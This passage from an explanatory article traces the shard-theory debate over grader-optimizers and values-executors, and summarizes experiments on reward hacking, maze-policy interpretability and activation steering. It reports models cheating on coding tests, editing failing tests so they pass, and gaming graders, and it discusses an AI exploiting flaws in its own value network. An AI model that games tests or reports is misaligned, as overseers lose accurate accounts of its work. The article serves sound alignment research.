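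Turner also compared the dispute to one about gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, which adjusts a network to reduce its error. Gradient descent doesn't always find the minimum error, since a small language model can reach a lower error by learning from a larger one than by training directly. Turner thought the common summary of gradient descent as minimizing error was therefore misleading, and that it was similarly misleading to summarize an agent as trying to get high evaluations. Shah agreed that the details mattered but couldn't see which conclusion they changed. If an agent's safety depends on its history of rewards, Turner has to explain how a trainer would reward the right things. Elsewhere, he had sketched a way to train a diamond-making AI, but his comparison of the two designs took their training for granted.

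Shah set three requirements for a useful definition of a grader-optimizer. It must include approval-directed agents and the systems that amplification or debate (a scheme in which AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge) might produce. It must exclude Turner's pseudocode. It must also imply a high probability of disaster, for a reason that doesn't apply equally to values-executors.

Shah tried two definitions of a grader-optimizer. In the first, the planner thinks about the grader, but Turner's reflective agents also think about their own judgement in order to protect it. In the second, the grader is complicit and approves of plans to trick it. Shah thought the second definition could be made to work, but it wouldn't settle whether approval-directed agents count as grader-optimizers. Turner rejected it because the diamond grader in his example plays no part in the decision.

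Turner admitted that he was still somewhat confused about the exact distinction, and that this was partly why he had relied on examples. He then proposed that a grader-optimizer plans over how the grader would evaluate a plan, while other agents just use the grader to bid a plan up or down. He didn't think this was sufficient either. Another commenter suggested comparing features that come in degrees, such as how far an agent's search strays from familiar plans and how well it can predict its own distractions. Turner liked the emphasis on mechanisms but still believed there was a natural category.

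Evaluation-child is a clear enough case of grader optimization even without a definition of the term. The lack of a definition matters more for Turner's advice against approval-directed agents, because readers can't check whether such agents count as grader optimizers. Turner suggested that he and Shah now agreed that these agents count, but Shah said no.

### Shards that become explicit goals

Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, argued that a sufficiently capable agent would stop being steered by its shards in the way Turner described. In his example, a pandemic closes value-child's school and the boy goes to live with his grandmother on a tropical island. She bakes him cakes and never disciplines him, and he can put off his recorded lectures indefinitely. His hard-work shards developed around classrooms and talkative friends, so they are of little use here. But he can notice that he tends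 to work hard, conclude that he values hard work, and make a plan for spotting new distractions. He then has an explicit goal, which he can maximize. This was Ruthenis's answer to Turner's claim that maximizing a value is a type error.

Ruthenis expected a superintelligent AI to do this with all its values and combine them into a single formula, which might look very different from the shards it came from. A kind person with shards for not killing, cheering people up and being a good friend might turn them into a utilitarian theory and do extreme things in its name. An AI might decide that its concern for humans had really been about some more abstract purpose that doesn't need humans. Ruthenis called the result a wrapper-mind, a mind that single-mindedly pursues one fixed goal.

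*In defense of wrapper minds*, a longer version of the case, argues that each new training situation carries some information about the intended target. Perfectly varied training, continued until the agent makes no errors, would therefore produce an agent that pursues this target in every situation. Real training falls short of this, but the agent could compensate by working out what the target is and deciding to pursue it.

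A defender of shard theory replied that it takes a shard to make the boy adopt his explicit goal and keep it in mind. Ruthenis and the defender argued about a man who bets that he can sleep in a haunted house. Ruthenis said that the man might never picture the house in detail, so his fear of spiders wouldn't stop him, whereas an explicit rule to avoid spiders would make him check for them. The defender answered that without a shard for avoiding spiders, the man would check, notice that the plan involved them, and carry on. The defender also doubted that many kind children grow up to abandon their values for a theory.

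Ruthenis and the defender agreed that much of their disagreement came from different views of how minds make plans. Ruthenis thought minds have a separate, fairly simple search algorithm that works for any goal. The defender thought planning is only shards responding to the results of their own earlier activity.

Turner criticized Ruthenis's search algorithm, which Ruthenis called the GPS, for general-purpose search. In a comment thread titled *I don’t think the GPS “searches over all relevant plans”*, he objected that Ruthenis had built in an argmin, a step that picks the option with the lowest score and so has the same problems as argmax. He suspected that this step had caused any grader-optimization problems that reappeared in Ruthenis's analysis. In *What does it mean to ask “how hard should I optimize”?*, part of the same discussion, he wrote that including the step made him extremely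 nervous even if it turned out not to be central. Ruthenis replied that his original version had worked without it. Turner also thought wrapper-minds were extremely unlikely to arise.

Even if Ruthenis is right, a boy who maximizes hard work hasn't turned into evaluation-child. But Turner could no longer claim nearly as much tolerance for imperfect values. A slightly wrong shard may do little harm while it is one influence among many, but a superintelligence maximizing a slightly wrong formula could do great harm.

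## Where the two sides part and what later evidence shows

Turner tried to pin down his disagreement with Shah by rating how hard two steps would be for each kind of agent. The first step is to give an agent the intended motivation, and the second is to get good outcomes from an agent that has it. He gave his own ratings and guessed Shah's:

| Step | Kind of agent | Turner | Shah, by Turner's guess |
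|---|---|---|---|
| Instilling the motivation | Grader-optimizer | Very, very hard | Hard |
| Instilling the motivation | Values-executor | Moderate to hard | Hard |
| Getting good outcomes from it | Grader-optimizer | Extremely hard | Very hard |
| Getting good outcomes from it | Values-executor | Hard | Hard |

Turner concluded that they mostly disagreed about the first step. Shah didn't think this resolved the dispute, because he still couldn't tell which agents Turner counted as grader-optimizers. The guesses imply that values-executors are the easier option for Shah too, yet he had said elsewhere that he would choose grader-optimizers if he had to pick one.

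The ratings are opinions, but researchers can study some of the questions behind them.

### Turner's recipe for a diamond-maker

Shah had asked how value-child's mother would manage to instil the right values. Turner's answer was a story about training an AI to make lots of diamonds. The story counts as a success even if the AI kills everyone, because Turner wanted to know whether designers could choose an AI's goal at all before asking which goal they should choose. It goes roughly like this:

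1. Train a large model to predict text, images and other data, and then to imitate people carrying out tasks. Some of these people are walking towards diamonds because they want them, so the model should learn what a diamond is.
2. Let the model control a robot. Reward it for approaching diamonds, and penalize it for approaching sapphires, chairs or shiny white objects that aren't diamonds. Turner imagined between 50 and 1,000 of these trials.
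3. Set it harder tasks, such as mazes and games of chess, with a diamond at the end of each.
4. Continue until the AI understands how training changes it. It should then protect its interest in diamonds, since losing that interest would mean fewer diamonds.

The second step matters most because the model already has a concept of a diamond but not yet of its own training, so it can't behave well just to get through it. Turner expected the easiest change to the network to be something like "if a diamond is nearby, approach it". Every later reward also involves a diamond, so this influence should grow more than an influence toward mazes or chess.

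Turner expected some side effects, including a desire for power and weaker desires for approval and reward. At the end of the story, the AI's shards reach an agreement and merge into one stable utility function. This is close to the explicit goal Ruthenis predicted, except that Turner expected the interest in diamonds to survive the merger.

Turner defended this approach to training in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, a December 2022 post that argued against solving outer alignment first and then inner alignment. He compared the training signal to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. A reward for approaching diamonds would be a terrible goal for a diamond-maker, since an AI that maximized it might keep approaching diamonds instead of making them, but training with that reward could still be a good way to give the AI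 an interest in diamonds. Turner added that people don't get their values by adopting their brains' reward signals as a goal, and that human brains are the only place where anyone has seen human values form.

On this view, a trainer still has to give sound rewards, but only in situations that come up during training.

### What happens when the rewards are wrong

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, called errors in the rewards a fatal flaw in the story. He argued that failing to reward the AI for some real diamonds would do little harm, but rewarding it for a convincing fake would be much worse, because that would strengthen its interest in things that *look* like diamonds. People's mistakes also tend to follow patterns that an AI can learn. Wentworth mentioned an earlier experiment with human ratings, in which an AI learned to hold a gripper in front of a ball so that it appeared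 to grasp the ball.

Quintin Pope expected the AI to develop both interests, along with many others based on slightly different ideas of what a diamond is. Turner found this reassuring because, if the AI's decisions are a compromise among many interests, there is a better chance that one of them is an interest in real diamonds. Wentworth replied that the interests could all be wrong in similar ways, and that those that best matched the trainer's mistakes might come to dominate the AI's decisions.

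How much this matters depends on how quickly a shard gains influence. Suppose a trainer gives 1,000 rewards, of which 20 are for convincing fakes. An interest in real diamonds would predict 980 of the rewards, and an interest in diamond-like things would predict all 1,000. If each correct prediction adds the same amount of influence, the interest in diamond-like things ends up about 2 percent stronger. If each one multiplies influence by 1.1, it ends up nearly seven times as strong. Wentworth expected something like the second case, and Turner said he hadn't made up his mind.

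Nate Soares worried instead that a robot whose training was always about diamonds would never become very intelligent. Turner thought there was a strong case that an AI that did become intelligent would keep its interest in diamonds, but he agreed that the question needed more serious work, such as a mathematical theory of how coalitions of values behave.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

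Wentworth worried about mistaken rewards. A later experiment found that training can go wrong even when every example ends in the right answer. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Turner gave the language model GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems, each with some tests that its code should pass. One test in each problem was wrong, so a model could pass it only by cheating, for example by writing code that recognized that test's input and returned the wrong answer the test required.

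In the experiment, the researchers first told the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it cheated 28 percent of the time. They then threw away every answer in which it cheated and trained the model on the honest answers, with the instruction to cheat removed from the prompt.

The trained model cheated more on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the instruction in during training, the same honest answers made the model cheat less.

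Azarbal and colleagues think the reasoning that the model wrote before each answer explains the result. The model mentioned the tests in half of these passages, stated an intention to pass them in 32 percent, and noted that one was wrong in 20 percent. In one passage, it considered adding a special case for the incorrect tests, then decided to start with the correct logic. Training on this answer rewards the honest code, but it also teaches the model to think about cheating when nobody has suggested it.

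The training set had only 146 examples, though Azarbal checked many of them by hand and removed two or three cheating answers that the automatic judge had missed. The researchers also trained other models on the same examples. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated a lot, cheated less. But all of them cheated more than they did after training with the original instruction left in. A model that already thinks about cheating may learn little from the reasoning and more from the honest answers.

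Turner called the result a win for his view that reward strengthens the thinking that led to it. The result supports that view, but also Shah's worry about the AI that makes real diamonds while thinking about pretty, transparent rocks. A trainer following Turner's recipe would therefore have to pay attention to why the AI approached the diamond, much as Foster had suggested.

One commenter on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* pointed out that the experiment concerns reasoning the model wrote down, whereas Turner's broader claim is about the computation inside the network. Training makes the written words more likely in whatever way is easiest, which may not involve the computation that first produced them. Another commenter suggested training on the answers without the reasoning, and Azarbal agreed that this would be valuable. The researchers don't think their mechanism explains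 why leading models cheat today.

### Several goals in one small network

Turner's claim that values can be imperfect relies on values being made up of many separate influences that depend on context. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues looked for such influences in a small network that moves a mouse through mazes. During training, cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

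They studied about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse had to choose between the two. Using three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point where the paths split, they correctly predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance to the cheese affected the outcome even after they accounted for the number of steps, so the mouse seemed to be drawn to cheese that was visibly close.

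The researchers also found that 11 of the 128 channels (grids of numbers) partway through the network tracked the position of the cheese. Replacing the values in these 11 channels with values from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else changed the mouse's most likely move in 40 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent when the values came from a different maze with the cheese in the same place. The researchers could often send the mouse to a place they chose by raising one of the 32,768 numbers in the 128 channels. Moving the cheese itself worked even better, which suggests that other parts of the network were tracking it too.

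Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, tried a similar approach on language models. They ran a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and recorded the difference in its internal activity. They then added this difference to the model's activity while it responded to another prompt. At the best setting, adding a difference computed for weddings made GPT-2-XL bring up weddings more than 90 percent of the time, up from about 2 percent. The method had less effect on toxic language. It lowered the average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 for the OPT model, whose writing also became less fluent, and from 0.114 to 0.108 for LLaMA-3.

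The maze study is good evidence that training can produce several goals and that the situation determines which one guides behavior. The steering results are weaker evidence about values, since a model that keeps bringing up weddings may not value them. A commenter on *Team Shard Status Report* noted that researchers already expected simple models to follow rules of thumb. He asked whether models that play games like CoinRun or Minecraft plan well enough to test claims specific to shard theory.

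The maze network can't predict the effects of its own thinking, so it can't show whether a reflective agent would avoid plans that fool it. It also can't show whether an agent's many influences would eventually merge into one goal. Another reader complained that shard theory hardly explains how simple rules such as "if a diamond is nearby, go to it" become shards that negotiate like little agents. Turner agreed that the gap was substantial.

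### Would a planner exploit its own values?

In a 2023 discussion of capable planners, one reader asked why a powerful AI's safety should have to withstand attack if the AI isn't trying to break it. Another answered that the attack would come from the AI's own planning.

He described an AI that comes up with possible actions, predicts their results, scores those results with a "value network", and takes the action with the best score. If the network also gave high scores to "liemonds", fake diamonds that are much easier to make, the AI would find out how to make them and produce them in huge numbers.

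A defender of Turner's view agreed that this AI would be optimizing the value network's output, but he didn't think every capable AI had to work this way. An AI could query its planner for ways to get diamonds without searching for ways to get the highest score. It might then read about how people make diamonds, or go to a jeweller. It would end up with diamonds because making liemonds is a different process that it has no particular reason to look into.

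The critic thought a smart AI would come up with liemonds anyway, just as a person who values saving lives might decide to upload people's minds to a computer even though nothing in their past taught them to value this. The critic also described how training could produce an AI that likes looking for exploits. Suppose the AI finds a flaw in its value network every 100 training steps, and the trainers need 50 steps to fix it. During those 50 steps, the AI is rewarded for trying strange tricks. The fix then changes the value network but doesn't penalize this habit. The defender expected the habit to fade because the AI would always be rewarded for making diamonds.

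The defender's reply works if capable AIs treat their values as he described, but the critic's design is ordinary. The mind-uploading example is harder to interpret because the person may not be making a mistake by their own standards. That makes the example closer to Byrnes's point that an AI can be happy with a plan its designer would hate.

### Do trained models aim at the grader?

Models often get high scores in ways their designers didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking. Longterm Wiki's *Reward Hacking* reports that o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025, did this in 1 to 2 percent of task attempts. It also reports that the rate was 43 times higher when the model could see how its work would be scored.

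This doesn't show that o3 is a grader-optimizer. A model might edit a failing test so that it always passes because similar edits earned rewards in training and have become a habit. Or it might have worked out how someone will score the code and chosen the edit to get a high score. Seeing the scoring method would make cheating easier in both cases.

An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by giving the model an unfamiliar task where the old trick no longer works and honest work scores badly. A model acting out of habit would probably try the old trick anyway or give up on cheating. A model aiming for a high score would try to find out how the scoring worked and look for a new trick. Giving up easier or more useful work to do this would be stronger evidence that the score was its main goal.

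Researchers could also look inside the model, as Mini and colleagues did with the mouse. If they found activity that tracked the expected score, they could change it and see whether the model chose a different plan. The model's written reasoning is less reliable evidence. In the perfect-labels experiment, about a third of the written reasoning included an intention to pass the tests, even though every one of those answers was honest.

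*Steering RL Training* compares several ways of preventing reward hacking in models trained in an environment with a loophole. The baseline is a model trained without the loophole. Comparisons like this can show which methods reduce cheating, but not why a model cheated. The reason matters because a model that has only learned a habit may be fine once the habit is gone, while one that optimizes for a high score may search for another loophole.

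Researchers have also tried telling models during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The models still learn to hack, but the hacking no longer leads them to misbehave in other ways. This fits Turner's view that the same reward can teach different things depending on the thinking behind the behaviour. It also means that hacking alone reveals little about a model's goals.

If trained models turned out to care mainly about their scores, Turner's warning about grader-optimizers would become more urgent, but his alternative would look harder to build. Weaker signs of caring about a score wouldn't count against his position, since his own account of how training might go includes a mild desire for reward.

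### What became of shard theory

Turner later said he got stuck and burned out before he could get past the introductory material. Readers, including some who he thought hadn't understood it, kept telling him they already knew it. He also felt that more theory mattered less until he had confirmed some of his basic suspicions, so he turned to experiments. He counted the maze study as evidence for one of these, that real systems develop several goals that depend on the situation. He has since moved his writing to his own website, saying LessWrong didn't meet his standards for discourse.

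One critic argued that shard theory isn't a theory or even a hypothesis, because many machine-learning researchers already assume that networks are collections of rules of thumb. Turner replied that he was interested in how such rules combine and gradually build up intelligence, which that assumption doesn't cover. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* describes the theory as incomplete rather than wrong, but says that its uses so far have probably caused more mistakes than progress. Its author had expected the more goal-directed shards to eventually take control, and wasn't sure whether the theory was meant to describe what happens after that.

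Turner's idea about reward has held up better than the rest of the theory. He said it helped him suggest the perfect-labels experiment, although his prediction was less precise than the result. Some readers objected that researchers were already discussing models that earn rewards for the wrong reasons before 2022. Others thought he deserved credit for suggesting the experiment, even if many people could have guessed the result. Azarbal has since worked on a method that reverses the experiment's procedure. It collects a model's answers to prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then trains the model on those answers with prompts that are more tolerant of it.
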